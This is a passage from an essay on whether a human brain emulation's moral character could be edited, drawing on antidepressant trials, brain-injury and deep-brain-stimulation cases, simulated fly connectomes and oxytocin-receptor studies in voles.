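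Siegel and Crockett describe a study in which people became less selfish in a version of the prisoner's dilemma after two weeks on citalopram. But in the trial reported in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, 66 volunteers took a closely related drug or a placebo for at least three weeks, and those on the drug became less responsive to reward and punishment. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* reports that people on the drug learned less from punishment. A ruler already gets little honest feedback, and one who learned less from bad results would take longer to abandon a harmful policy.

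A living brain adjusts to a drug over weeks, which is partly why the drug's effects change. An emulation edited to mimic the drug might adjust in the same way and undo the edit. If the brain model left out those adjustments, the edit would last, but the emulation would be in a permanent state that no human has been in, and researchers could not predict its behavior from trials on people.

None of these trials tested whether behavior changed across many situations, as it would if a trait had changed. The closest are some of the experiments that Denson and colleagues reviewed, which used questionnaires about lasting aggressiveness, mostly with patients or offenders. In one, violent prisoners in Spain described themselves as much less aggressive after three sessions of stimulation, but prisoners have an obvious incentive to say so.

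Two of the trials put people in something like a ruler's position, because the strangers affected by their choices could not answer back. In the shock experiment, citalopram raised the amount of money people would give up to spare a stranger pain by about two thirds. In Hu's experiment, rhythmic brain stimulation led students to make one more generous choice in every hundred when sharing tokens with a stranger. Neither experiment shows whether the volunteers were also kinder to their colleagues that week. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months, watch them in several kinds of situation and ask those around them what had changed, without anyone knowing who had received the treatment.

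## What do brain injuries and implanted electrodes show about changing character?

Brain injuries and implanted electrodes can change people for years, so they resemble what an emulation's makers would want to do more closely than a pill or 20 minutes of electrical stimulation does. An injury destroys tissue, much as an edit might delete a group of simulated neurons. An electrode changes how one spot in the brain behaves for as long as the current flows. Almost none of these injuries or implants were intended to make anyone more moral, so most of the evidence concerns side effects.

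### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the skull of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont, and destroyed part of his left frontal lobe. He lived until 1860. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that the accident had left him "fitful, irreverent" and impatient with advice. Harlow also wrote that Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage". Later writers often turned this into the story of a reliable man who became a psychopath.

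*Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* (Schleim, 2022) argues that the records don't support that story. Harlow published his detailed account about 20 years after the accident, when Gage had been dead for eight years. Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who spent about two months with Gage roughly a year after the accident, declared him completely recovered in body and mind. Both doctors had a theory to defend. Harlow leaned towards phrenology, which assigned each character trait to its own part of the brain, while Bigelow rejected the idea that mental functions have separate locations. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* points out that nobody gave Gage a detailed psychological assessment.

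Gage later worked with horses on a farm and drove stagecoaches in Chile, where he had to keep to a timetable and deal with passengers. A doctor in South America saw "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties", though he had not known Gage before the accident. Malcolm Macmillan, who collected the historical evidence, thinks the routine of this work helped Gage recover. Schleim adds that Gage's brain injury may not explain all of his bad behaviour. He had a shattered skull and a damaged eye, people may have treated him differently, and the railway company refused to take him back. Of the 25 journal articles on Gage that Schleim could assess, 23 described a change of personality, 13 described behaviour like a psychopath's, and only four mentioned his recovery.

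Gage probably behaved worse for a while, but his case can't show that a particular part of the frontal lobe keeps people decent. Harlow and Bigelow disagreed about whether he had changed, partly because nobody had recorded his character before the accident. The makers of an emulation would have the same argument about their copy unless they first collected detailed records of the original, preferably from people with no stake in the result.

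### Knowing what is right and not doing it

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, provides better evidence. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that early case studies of such damage found profound disruptions of personality and behaviour. One of the best-known patients is EVR, whom the neurologists Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. He had been a successful accountant and a family man until surgeons removed a tumour from this region when he was 35. Afterwards he lost his savings in a bad business venture, went through two divorces and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. His intelligence scores were still well above average, and in later tests he reasoned about social and moral problems at least as well as healthy people.

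EVR could no longer run his life by the standards he could still explain, though he had not become cruel. Asking an emulation with the same damage about its moral views would not reveal the problem. His case also counts against relying on indirect enhancement alone, since his moral reasoning was intact and improving it would not have helped him.

In 1999 Steven Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage as infants. Both lied, stole and showed little guilt, though they had grown up in stable homes and their siblings had no such problems. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on tests of moral reasoning. The researchers concluded that people injured as adults keep the moral knowledge they already had, while people injured as infants may never acquire it. Two patients are weak evidence for this. A review, *The neurobiology of moral sense*, reports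 that attempts to correct the behaviour of people with early damage repeatedly fail.

An emulation copied from an adult would start with the adult's moral knowledge, so a careless edit to this region would more likely leave it like EVR than like Anderson's patients. But the early-injury cases raise doubts about a natural fallback plan of editing first and teaching the emulation afterwards. If the edit impairs the emulation's ability to learn from bad consequences, the teaching may not work.

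In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. In one dilemma, villagers hiding from soldiers can avoid discovery only by smothering a crying baby. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of killing one person to save several, but they rejected selfish killings as firmly as everyone else. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel also found that people with this kind of damage refused more unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Both results are the opposite of citalopram's effects on healthy volunteers.

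Nobody who knows how EVR lived would want a ruler with his injury, even though someone who thinks that only results matter could call the patients' answers a moral improvement. Damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, can push judgement the other way. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* reports that people with this damage more often gave answers that rule out certain acts whatever the consequences. Answers to moral dilemmas therefore seem fairly easy to shift in either direction, and an editor who shifted an emulation's answers would learn little about how it would behave.

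### Head wounds and aggression

The Vietnam Head Injury Study followed American soldiers who survived penetrating brain wounds. A man's temperament may affect his chance of being wounded, but it hardly affects which part of his brain is hit, so comparing men with wounds in different places is fairer than most comparisons in this field. Grafman, Schwab and colleagues (1996), in *Frontal lobe injuries, violence, and aggression*, studied 279 of these veterans and 57 uninjured ones more than ten years after their service in Vietnam. A relative or friend of each man, usually his wife, answered questions about 15 kinds of aggressive feeling or behaviour, from being easily annoyed to getting into fights. He scored a point for each one he showed at least sometimes.

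Men with ventromedial damage scored higher for aggression than both the uninjured men and those with wounds elsewhere. The difference was mostly in what they said and felt. In some groups of patients, up to 60 per cent were easily annoyed, but even among men with purely frontal wounds, no more than 14 per cent got into fights. The men with purely frontal wounds were as intelligent as the uninjured men and no more depressed. The amount of tissue lost made no difference, so a small ventromedial wound could affect a man's temper more than a large wound elsewhere. Some men with ventromedial damage were not aggressive, though, and some uninjured men were.

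The patients and their families often disagreed. Among the men who told a neurologist that they had never been violent, 18 per cent had a relative or friend who called them aggressive and violent. Among those who admitted violence, only 32 per cent had a relative or friend who mentioned it in answer to an open question. Men with damage only in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, tended not to notice the aggression that their families reported, while men with damage at the front of the temporal lobe reported more anger than their families saw. The researchers suggest that some families may have held back because they filled in the form with the patient in the room.

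Patients with orbitofrontal damage can be sincerely wrong about whether they have changed. An edit to the same region of an emulation might produce the same blind spot, so the emulation's own account of whether the edit changed it may be unreliable.

Head injuries in general show the same pattern. Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies and combined the figures from 17. About 29 per cent of patients had changes severe enough for a diagnosis of personality disorder resulting from the injury. Estimates of the share with any personality change ranged from 43 to 74 per cent, depending on how the researchers adjusted for weak and missing studies. The most common complaints were irritability, depression and mood swings, and only three studies mentioned a loss of empathy.

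The changes usually last. In one group of patients with severe injuries, 60 per cent of relatives saw a change of personality after one year and 74 per cent after five. In another group, initially of 19 patients, 69 per cent of the patients and 80 per cent of the relatives thought the patient had changed, but there was almost no agreement between them about which traits were different. Burns and colleagues found no drug trials for these changes, not even uncontrolled ones, and no reports of psychological therapy for them. One rehabilitation programme seemed to help. Doctors have studied damaged character for decades and still have little idea how to repair it. An editor who made an emulation worse should therefore expect to restore a saved state, because a second edit might not repair the damage.

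### Injuries that came before crimes

A few people with no history of crime start breaking the law after a brain injury. *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (Darby, Horn and colleagues, 2018) examined 17 published cases in which the injury clearly came before the crimes. No single brain region was damaged in all of them, so the researchers used scans of healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at each damaged spot. All 17 spots were linked to the same network in this way. Another 23 cases, in which the order of events was less certain, gave the same result.

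The network includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards and understanding what other people think. It does not include the regions most involved in empathy or cognitive control. This fits Bloom's claim that low empathy does not predict violence, but fits less well with his claim that poor self-control does.

The result is weaker than it sounds, partly because only a small minority of people with damage in any of these places ever commit a crime. Michael Fox, one of the researchers, said that nobody yet knew how well the method could predict behaviour (Harvard Gazette, *Harvard researchers intrigued by possible link between brain lesions, criminal behavior*, 2017). In comments published by the Science Media Centre, an expert pointed out that doctors tend to write up a case only when an injury seems to explain the crime. The study also inferred the connections from other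 people's brains, because nobody had scanned the patients before they were injured. Dugré and Potvin (2022), in *The origins of evil*, analysed the same 17 lesions using brain activity recorded during tasks and found much more variety, with only weak overlap between cases.

More recent work has not settled on one network. Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, studied 61 people who became aggressive or irritable after a brain lesion, 29 of whom were also in the study by Darby and colleagues. The lesions fell into two clusters, with 14 linked to the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to drive motivation, and 47 linked to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers think aggression may come from disturbed motivation in the smaller cluster and from lost self-restraint in the larger one. A University of Colorado team, also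 studying 17 people who had turned to crime, instead emphasised a single bundle of nerve fibres that connects the amygdala, which processes emotion, with the orbitofrontal cortex (CU Anschutz, *Certain brain injuries may be linked to violent crime*).

If these studies are even roughly right, the brain has no "moral centre" that an editor could strengthen, or avoid while editing something else. A change meant to improve an emulation's memory could affect its conduct through connections the editor hadn't considered. The researchers had to estimate each patient's connections from scans of other people, but an emulation's makers could trace the emulation's own connections.

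### Damage that made people better

*Neural correlates of improvements in personality and behavior following a neurological event* (King and Manzel, 2020) describes the nearest thing to accidental moral enhancement. It covers 97 patients who had had a stroke, an operation to remove a benign tumour or a similar event. Once each patient's condition had settled, a relative or friend rated their social behaviour, irritability, emotional flatness, distress and ability to plan. Some patients had improved in one or more of these areas, and the improvements were most consistently linked to damage at the very front of the brain on both sides and in the front part of the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

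The patients who improved had been more disturbed than the others before the illness. King and Manzel suggest that the damage muted emotions that had been too strong. A stroke that calmed a man with a terrible temper might make him easier to live with, while the same stroke could make a placid man listless.

There are ordinary explanations too. A wife looking after a man who has had a stroke may remember their earlier quarrels as worse than they were. People with the most extreme ratings also have the most room to improve. And improvement in one area was enough to count, so a patient who became less irritable could also have become worse at planning. The role of the dorsolateral region is puzzling, because in the experiments that Denson and colleagues combined, a current meant to make that region more active reduced aggression in people who had not been provoked. Either damage and stimulation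 can calm people for different reasons, or at least one of the findings is wrong.

The finding that improvement depends on where a person starts weakens the case for editing emulations. Their makers would presumably choose to emulate people who were already kind and even-tempered, and such people have the least to gain from having their emotions muted.

### Electrodes and the subthalamic nucleus

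In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place thin electrodes in a chosen part of the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, which sends a weak current. *Losing Meaning* explains that a remote control can switch the device on or off and adjust its settings. Doctors use it mainly for epilepsy and for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. They also use it for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and researchers are testing it for depression and anorexia.

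Electrodes implanted to treat Parkinson's disease usually target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps the brain hold back an action. Stimulating it can greatly reduce tremor and stiffness, but it can also make people impulsive. In a 2007 experiment by Michael Frank and colleagues, patients learned which symbols were more likely to win and then chose between pairs of them. People normally slow down when two options are almost equally good. Patients did so with the current off, but not with it on, when they sometimes even sped up. An emulation's makers could easily cause a similar fault by speeding up its decisions, and the fault might not show until the emulation faced a choice between nearly equal options.

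Some patients become manic. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a man whose stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but left him euphoric and reckless with money, and drugs for mania did not help. When the doctors switched the current off, his judgement returned and he could see that he had been ill, but he could barely move. In that state, he chose to have it switched back on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. Another Dutch patient, whose electrodes treated his obsessive-compulsive disorder, developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs that disappeared whenever the batteries ran down.

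These cases are better evidence than most injuries because the change came and went with the current, so the current probably caused it. They also show how much a change of character can depend on a setting that someone else controls. The Dutch patient could judge his mania only when he was free of it. An emulation's makers could similarly ask an unedited copy what it thinks of the edited one, though the two might disagree.

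Many changes after surgery have more than one possible cause. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some Parkinson's patients have developed hypersexuality and others apathy. The drugs that raise dopamine in Parkinson's disease can also cause hypersexuality and compulsive gambling. Doctors can usually lower the dose after the operation, and patients who relied on the drugs for motivation may then become apathetic. The EARLYSTIM trial, which randomly assigned 251 patients to surgery plus drugs or to drugs alone, helps separate these effects. Its analysis of behaviour, published in 2018, found that after two years the patients with electrodes behaved better overall, partly because they needed less medication. The trial excluded people who were already severely ill, so it does not rule out serious harm to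 a minority.

### Stimulation for severe aggression

Surgeons have also used electrodes to reduce aggression on purpose. Most of the patients have a severe intellectual disability or another neurodevelopmental condition, and attack other people or themselves. According to *Multi-centre analysis of networks and genes modulated by hypothalamic stimulation*, about 30 per cent of psychiatric patients treated for aggression don't respond to standard treatment. When surgeons operate on these patients, they usually place the electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, part of a small region at the base of the brain that helps control arousal and emotion. The study pooled patients from several hospitals and found that about nine in ten improved.

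*Deep brain stimulation may be a viable option* followed 12 patients for 18 months. Their overt aggression scores had fallen substantially after six months and were lower still after 12 and 18. The researchers compared patients only with their own earlier scores, so they could not show how similar patients would have fared without surgery. Children may also become calmer as they grow older, and families who agreed to brain surgery may be inclined to see improvement. Still, the effect was large, and it appeared in people for whom every other treatment had failed.

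This is the best evidence that people can deliberately make lasting improvements in conduct by acting directly on the brain. It is less clear what it shows about character. In the 1960s the Japanese surgeon Keiji Sano destroyed tissue in the same region to treat aggression, and called his operations "sedative" surgery. A patient who stops hitting people because he is less easily aroused has become safer without necessarily caring more about the people he used to hit. That may be all that matters to his family, but a ruler would also need to care about the people he governs.

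### How often does stimulation change personality?

In the 2000s and 2010s, ethicists often wrote about patients whose electrodes had made them feel like strangers to themselves. Some patients said they felt like a robot or had lost their vitality. In a 2018 paper, Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that this discussion went beyond the evidence. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found many that discussed changes in personality, identity or autonomy, but very few that had studied those changes directly. The same few cases kept recurring. The three called this literature a bubble that might need deflating, but agreed that the changes some patients reported were a serious concern. They asked for more research and better ways to measure the changes.

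In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues accepted that claims should match the evidence but doubted that the trials Gilbert and his colleagues wanted could show whether stimulation directly causes changes in personality. Savulescu, one of the coauthors, had earlier joined Persson in arguing for compulsory moral enhancement. According to the paper, a trial's usefulness depends on how the changes appear. For example, a trial that switched the current on and off for a few weeks would detect a mood that follows the current but miss a change that built up over a year. Relief from a disabling illness can also change how people live, whatever the electrode does to their character.

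The critics seem right that the changes are rare, but their opponents are right that a rare change can be real. A few cases in which the change reversed when the current was adjusted are enough to show that stimulation can alter conduct, but not to estimate how often it does. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021) still complained of a lack of randomised trials in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* Trials like EARLYSTIM measured behaviour and mood, which overlap with personality but are not the same.

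Assessments of character change also depend on who is asked. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study of 40 Parkinson's patients by Pham and colleagues. Three months after stimulation began, relatives rated the patients as less likely to think before acting, but the patients noticed no such change in themselves. The same article reports interviews with 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had implanted electrodes. As its title suggests, a patient can experience a large change as becoming more like the person they really are. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that such changes may be part of recovery, because people free of obsessive thoughts can act on what they want.

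Relatives are not neutral either. A husband who is used to making every decision for his wife may complain that she has become selfish when she is only well enough to disagree with him. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, researchers who work on self-adjusting stimulators also mention that some patients do not recognise or admit that their mental state is harming them. Thirty per cent of the researchers raised concerns about personality and identity, and one feared that someone might use the technology to change a person maliciously.

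A better method is to ask patients and relatives the same detailed questions. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* asked Parkinson's patients and their close relatives whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment. Both groups still had to answer from memory. The makers of an emulation could avoid relying on memory by running a copy saved before the edit and letting people who knew the original talk to both versions without knowing which was which.

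### Why character is easier to damage than to improve

Brain injuries have changed many people's character for the worse, but nobody has reliably improved a healthy person's. The comparison is uneven because an injury can permanently destroy a large piece of brain, while experiments on healthy people use mild treatments that wear off. No surgeon would implant an electrode in a healthy person to make them more generous, so nobody knows what one in the right place could do.

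Researchers have also looked harder for harm than for improvement. The Iowa Scales of Personality Change, a questionnaire for relatives, has 30 scales, and 26 of them measure traits known to change after ventromedial damage. The other four check for biased answers. A patient who became more honest or more concerned about strangers might not stand out on any of them. Families don't seek help when someone becomes slightly nicer after a stroke, and doctors rarely publish case reports about it.

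Even after allowing for this, there is good reason to expect character to be easier to damage than to improve. Decent conduct depends on noticing that something matters, caring about it, holding back a first impulse and learning from mistakes. Losing any one of these can be enough to spoil it, as with EVR, who lost the ability to act on what he knew but kept nearly everything else. Strengthening just one may achieve very little if the others limit what a person does. A lesion is also close to a random change, and most random changes to something this complicated make it worse.

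Nearly all the improvements in patients came from reducing something they had too much of. Stimulation has reduced violent attacks and obsessive thoughts, and the damage that King and Manzel studied may have muted emotions that were too strong. In the evidence from injuries and electrodes, no patient gained a concern for strangers that they had never had. An emulation's makers might therefore have some success in removing a violent temper, but they would have no precedent for adding the kind of concern that a ruler most needs.

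Working on an emulation would remove some of the practical obstacles, since its makers could change far less than a wound destroys and could undo the change. But a small error in the scan or the model could act like a brain injury, and the emulation might be as unaware of it as some of the wounded veterans were of their aggression. Its makers would need to look for such damage before trying to improve anything, and they would be wise to ask the original person's family.

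## How would a trait be edited in an emulation, and what else would change?

Unlike a brain injury, an edit to an emulation could change one kind of receptor, one type of cell or one synapse and leave the rest alone. But the emulation's makers would have to know what to change, and the evidence on that comes from simulated flies, living voles and, less directly, language models.

### The neuron equation

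An edit changes some part of the leaky integrate-and-fire equation, which governs a neuron's voltage V:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, set the resting voltage V₀ at −52 millivolts (mV), the firing threshold at −45 mV and τ at 20 milliseconds. Each spike from neuron j adds w × Aᵢⱼ to the input I of neuron i, where Aᵢⱼ is the synapse count from the wiring diagram and w is 0.275 mV. The input then fades:

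τₛ · dI/dt = −I

Here τₛ is 5 milliseconds. Because the threshold is 7 mV above the resting voltage, a steady input has to exceed 7 mV to make a neuron fire.

If neuron j fires f times a second through A synapses, it contributes about w × A × f × τₛ on average. With 100 synapses and 80 spikes a second, that comes to 0.275 × 100 × 80 × 0.005 = 11 mV, which is enough on its own.

A human emulation would probably need more elaborate neurons, but the same places for an edit would exist in any model of this kind.

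### From simulated drugs to simulated experience

The coarsest edit is a simulated drug, which multiplies w at every synapse that uses a particular transmitter or receptor. To imitate citalopram, which leaves serotonin in the synapse for longer, the makers would lengthen τₛ at serotonin synapses. In *From perception to valence*, researchers raised and lowered w across the whole fly brain to control how far activity spread from the taste neurons. Slower effects are harder to imitate. According to *The use of Drosophila to study sleep impairments in stimulant use disorder*, existing fly models are less suitable for dopamine's longer-term effects, such as changes in connection strength and gene activity.

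Simulated stimulation adds a current to I for every neuron near a chosen point, as an implanted electrode does. A simulated lesion sets Aᵢⱼ to zero for every connection to or from the chosen neurons. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, lesioned a 172,433-neuron model that controlled a simulated fly's body. The intact fly found all three odour sources in an arena every time. After a lesion of the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning, it still walked but found none in 20 runs. When the team removed the same number of neurons at random, the fly found 2.55 sources on average. The team had written the steering rule by hand to use the mushroom body's output, so the wiring supplied only the signal for steering.

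A finer edit changes one type of cell. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of the field, describes the most relevant example, which concerns aggression in flies. Wiring diagrams showed that two subtypes of a visual neuron inhibit each other's sources of information about fly-sized objects, which suggested that they act as a toggle switch. Neurons that control the fly's aggressive state connect to the same circuit. Experimenters then used light to trigger aggression in living flies and confirmed that it depended on the toggle. Changing those cells in a simulated fly might alter how readily it fights, but nobody knows of an equivalent switch in people.

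The makers could also change single entries of A. In Minnick's model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive the leg muscle, because in a living fly the link is partly electrical and the wiring diagram omits electrical links. The team added one connection by hand on each side, equivalent to at least 104 ordinary synapses, and the pathway worked.

Training changes the connections through experience. Minnick and colleagues paired a smell with an artificial dopamine signal while the simulated fly searched for food. A learning rule weakened the synapses of neurons that had just responded to the smell. Before training, all 20 flies reached the source of the smell. Afterwards none did, and they turned away from it. The result depended on the learning rate. At one rate every trained fly still approached the smell, and at three times that rate none did.

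The trained flies had not necessarily learned about the smell. In the unadjusted model, the dopamine signal alone produced the same avoidance, because most of the neurons that should have responded only to smells were firing all the time. After the team cut one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its strength, the flies learned to avoid the smell only if it had been paired with the signal. An emulation punished for cruelty might likewise become withdrawn in general and look reformed to anyone not observing it closely.

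### A worked example

Suppose that one "brake" neuron stops an emulation from lashing out at people, though no real trait is this simple. Distress in other people excites the brake by 11 mV. A "rivalry" neuron, firing 50 times a second, inhibits it through 80 synapses and takes away 5.5 mV. The remaining 5.5 mV is too little to make the brake fire, so the emulation lashes out. A nearby "alarm" neuron, which causes fear, gets 9.9 mV of excitation, loses 2.75 mV to the rivalry neuron and 1.4 mV to another inhibitory cell, and also stays silent. The makers want the brake to fire and the alarm to stay silent.

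The table gives each neuron's input and its approximate spikes per second, treating the input as a steady current.

| Edit | Change to the equation | Brake | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.5 mV, silent | 5.8 mV, silent |
| Simulated drug | Halve w at every inhibitory synapse | 8.3 mV, 25 spikes | 7.8 mV, 21 spikes |
| Simulated stimulation | Add 2 mV to I in the whole area | 7.5 mV, 18 spikes | 7.8 mV, 21 spikes |
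| Cell-type change | Silence the rivalry neuron | 11 mV, 45 spikes | 8.5 mV, 27 spikes |
| Rewritten connection | Halve A from rivalry to brake | 8.3 mV, 25 spikes | 5.8 mV, silent |
| Four training sessions | Cut all the rivalry neuron's connections by 10% each time | 7.4 mV, 16 spikes | 6.7 mV, silent |
| Eight training sessions | The same, for longer | 8.6 mV, 28 spikes | 7.3 mV, 16 spikes |

The drug, the current and the silenced neuron all make the emulation restrained but also fearful. Halving one connection avoids the fear, but the makers would have to know exactly which connection. Training works without that knowledge, but they would have to stop in time, because the alarm starts to fire after the sixth session. An overseer who counted only angry outbursts would see nothing wrong with any of the six edits.

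### What simulated flies have predicted

Shiu and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether such a model can predict the effect of switching neurons on and off. They activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar and watched a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Then they activated or silenced each of the 200 most responsive neurons in turn. Of these, 47 could make the motor neuron fire, and 14 of the 47 also weakened its response by at least a fifth when silenced. Silencing a neuron usually had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak, probably because a stronger signal can take other routes. Similarly, if an edit damaged an emulation's response to suffering, a test with a screaming victim might miss damage that a test with someone quietly desperate would reveal.

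To test the simulation on living flies, the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would lift the proboscis, and ten did. Of the 95 types predicted not to, four did. The simulation was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so guessing "no effect" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time. It is more informative that the simulation found ten of the 14. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91 per cent were correct, or 84 per cent without the light experiment.

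One successful prediction contradicted biologists' belief that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to food. In the simulation, these neurons suppressed feeding except when the sugar was strong, and living flies behaved the same way.

The failures are more worrying for anyone who wants to edit motives. The simulation did badly with inhibitory neurons because all its neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. It also missed a neuron called Usnea, which is needed for feeding and seems to work by releasing neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model leaves out. In people, motives such as trust and aggression depend a good deal on such signals.

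Minnick and colleagues later found that the same edit can have opposite effects in different brain states. In the simulated body, they strongly activated a steering neuron on one side. The fly turned away from that side when its smell neurons were silent, but towards it, as living flies do, when those neurons had normal background activity. Without the body, only seven of the 15 pathways they tested behaved as biologists expected. Most of the other eight were too weakly connected or needed something the model lacked, such as an electrical synapse or ongoing activity. If a steering neuron's effect can reverse, a change that calms an emulation in a quiet laboratory could agitate it in a crisis.

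Testing one change at a time can also mislead. In Minnick's unadjusted model, 68 per cent of the mushroom body's main cells responded to any smell, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in living flies. To find the cause of the excess, the team silenced 11 types of neighbouring neuron, all of which excite the smell pathway in the model. Adding up the effects of silencing each type alone suggested that silencing all 11 would leave 40 per cent of the cells active, but it left 3 per cent.

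Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, measure such surprises with a simple formula. If D is the damage to a behaviour and the intact model has none, the interaction between neurons a and b is

γ = D(a and b removed) − D(a removed) − D(b removed)

A positive γ means that the fly can lose either neuron but not both, so someone who tested them one at a time would call each unnecessary. A negative γ means that removing the second neuron does little further damage once the first is gone. In a simulation of fly walking, Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed that a known circuit of 148 neurons is enough to produce walking and that removing any one of its three connecting neurons stops it. Most of the interactions they measured were tiny, so the effects of removing neurons from this circuit are close to additive. They stress that all their results describe simulators, not animals.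 It is also unclear whether a trait like fairness would be as orderly as walking.

### Copying a trait without finding it

An emulation reproduces a person's behaviour by running simulated neurons together, each with its own properties and connections, so people could build one without understanding the person's character. None of the numbers describing those neurons stands for patience in the way that a setting in a photo editor stands for brightness.

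The feeding experiment illustrates the difference. Once Shiu's team had set w, signals from the sugar neurons reached the feeding motor neuron without anyone specifying a route. When the team shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 runs, so the route depends on the wiring. To find out which neurons the route used, the team still had to silence them one by one. Doing the same for a human emulation, with a one-minute test for each of 86 billion neurons, would take more than 160,000 years of simulated time, not counting tests of pairs. Running many fast copies could shorten the wait, and grouping neurons by type would greatly reduce the number of tests, but someone would still have to decide how to test for kindness in one minute.

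According to the Asimov Press essay on emulation, nobody yet understands how the firing of neurons relates to personality. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects emulations to arrive while people still understand brains poorly, so nobody will be able to reorganise them usefully "beyond a limited set of tweaks". Even so, he imagines an economy with 1,000 useful tweaks, though he expects workers to be good at their jobs mainly because employers copy the best people and train them well.

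If Hanson is right, the makers would have few tools beyond the simulated drugs in the table. They could perhaps calm an emulation, as doctors have calmed patients, but to get one that cares about strangers, they would have to copy a person who already does.

Hanson's forecast seems right for the first emulations, which matter most if power goes to whoever comes first. Shiu's team traced much of a feeding circuit soon after the fly's wiring diagram became available, but that circuit begins with known taste neurons and ends at a known muscle. Fairness has no single sense organ or muscle, so researchers would not know where to begin tracing. The forecast may be too pessimistic about later emulations, because an emulation would be the best tool anyone has had for studying a brain.

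Even if an emulation matched its original perfectly, we couldn't be sure how it would respond to an edit. Zanichelli and colleagues note that several different sets of parameter values can often reproduce the same recordings of neural activity. This matters for a simulated drug because, as Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, neurons with very different ion channels can behave alike and then respond unpredictably to the same disturbance.

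Suppose two teams emulate the same woman, and both copies talk and act exactly as she did. The same simulated drug might make one copy gentler and leave the other confused, because each team guessed different values for what it could not measure. According to *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of fly vision, a mechanism that researchers find in one trained model may not hold for others that do the task equally well.

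Fyon and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They simulated 200 networks of neurons that produce a four-legged animal's gait, with up to fivefold differences in the neurons' properties. Because a fixed change to the neurons would have been unreliable, they used a controller that measured each neuron's state and adjusted its channels until it reached a target firing pattern. This switched the networks from a gallop to a trot. An editor could likewise specify how certain neurons should respond and let software find a suitable dose for each cell. However, the target for an honest mind is unknown, unlike the pattern of leg movements in a gait.

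### One mechanism, many jobs

The genes and signalling molecules that shape moral conduct also evolved to do other things. Oxytocin triggers contractions in childbirth and the release of milk, and affects feeding, attachment, and bodily functions such as heart rate. Some of these effects would be irrelevant to software, but an emulation could still have a simulated appetite and simulated attachments to family and friends. Similarly, citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to cause pain both to strangers and to themselves.

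An edit may look harmless because its makers tested too few kinds of behaviour. Mahdavi and colleagues asked which neurons their simulated walker needed for two versions of a task. Their best solution kept 155 neurons for the first version and 149 for the second. Eleven neurons were left out of at least one solution, but only three were left out of both. Removing every neuron that the first version did not need would probably have ruined the walker's performance on the second.

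### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

Prairie voles are small rodents that form lasting pairs. Over decades of research, drugs that blocked the oxytocin receptor in adult voles disrupted this bond, and extra oxytocin encouraged it. In *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment*, Berendzen and Manoli (2022) review experiments in which teams, including their own, used gene editing to breed voles without the receptor. After a week of living with a partner, these voles still preferred that partner to a stranger. Another team found that such voles differed little from normal ones in most social behaviour, but behaved more repetitively and were less interested in unfamiliar animals.

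Berendzen and Manoli consider several explanations. The drugs may have acted on other receptors. Oxytocin may control only some components of bonding while other systems handle the rest. Or other genes may have compensated as the animals grew up without the receptor. In zebrafish, for example, reducing the activity of certain genes causes severe defects in the blood vessels, but fish that lack the same genes from the start look normal. In at least one case, this is because other genes become more active and compensate. Nobody has shown which explanation holds for voles, and more than one may be true.

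If other systems did compensate, they did not restore everything. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* reports that female voles without the receptor were less friendly to unfamiliar males when they first met, and that a brain region involved in reward responded less. Males without the receptor were friendlier to unfamiliar females. Testing only whether the animals ended up preferring their partners would have missed these changes.

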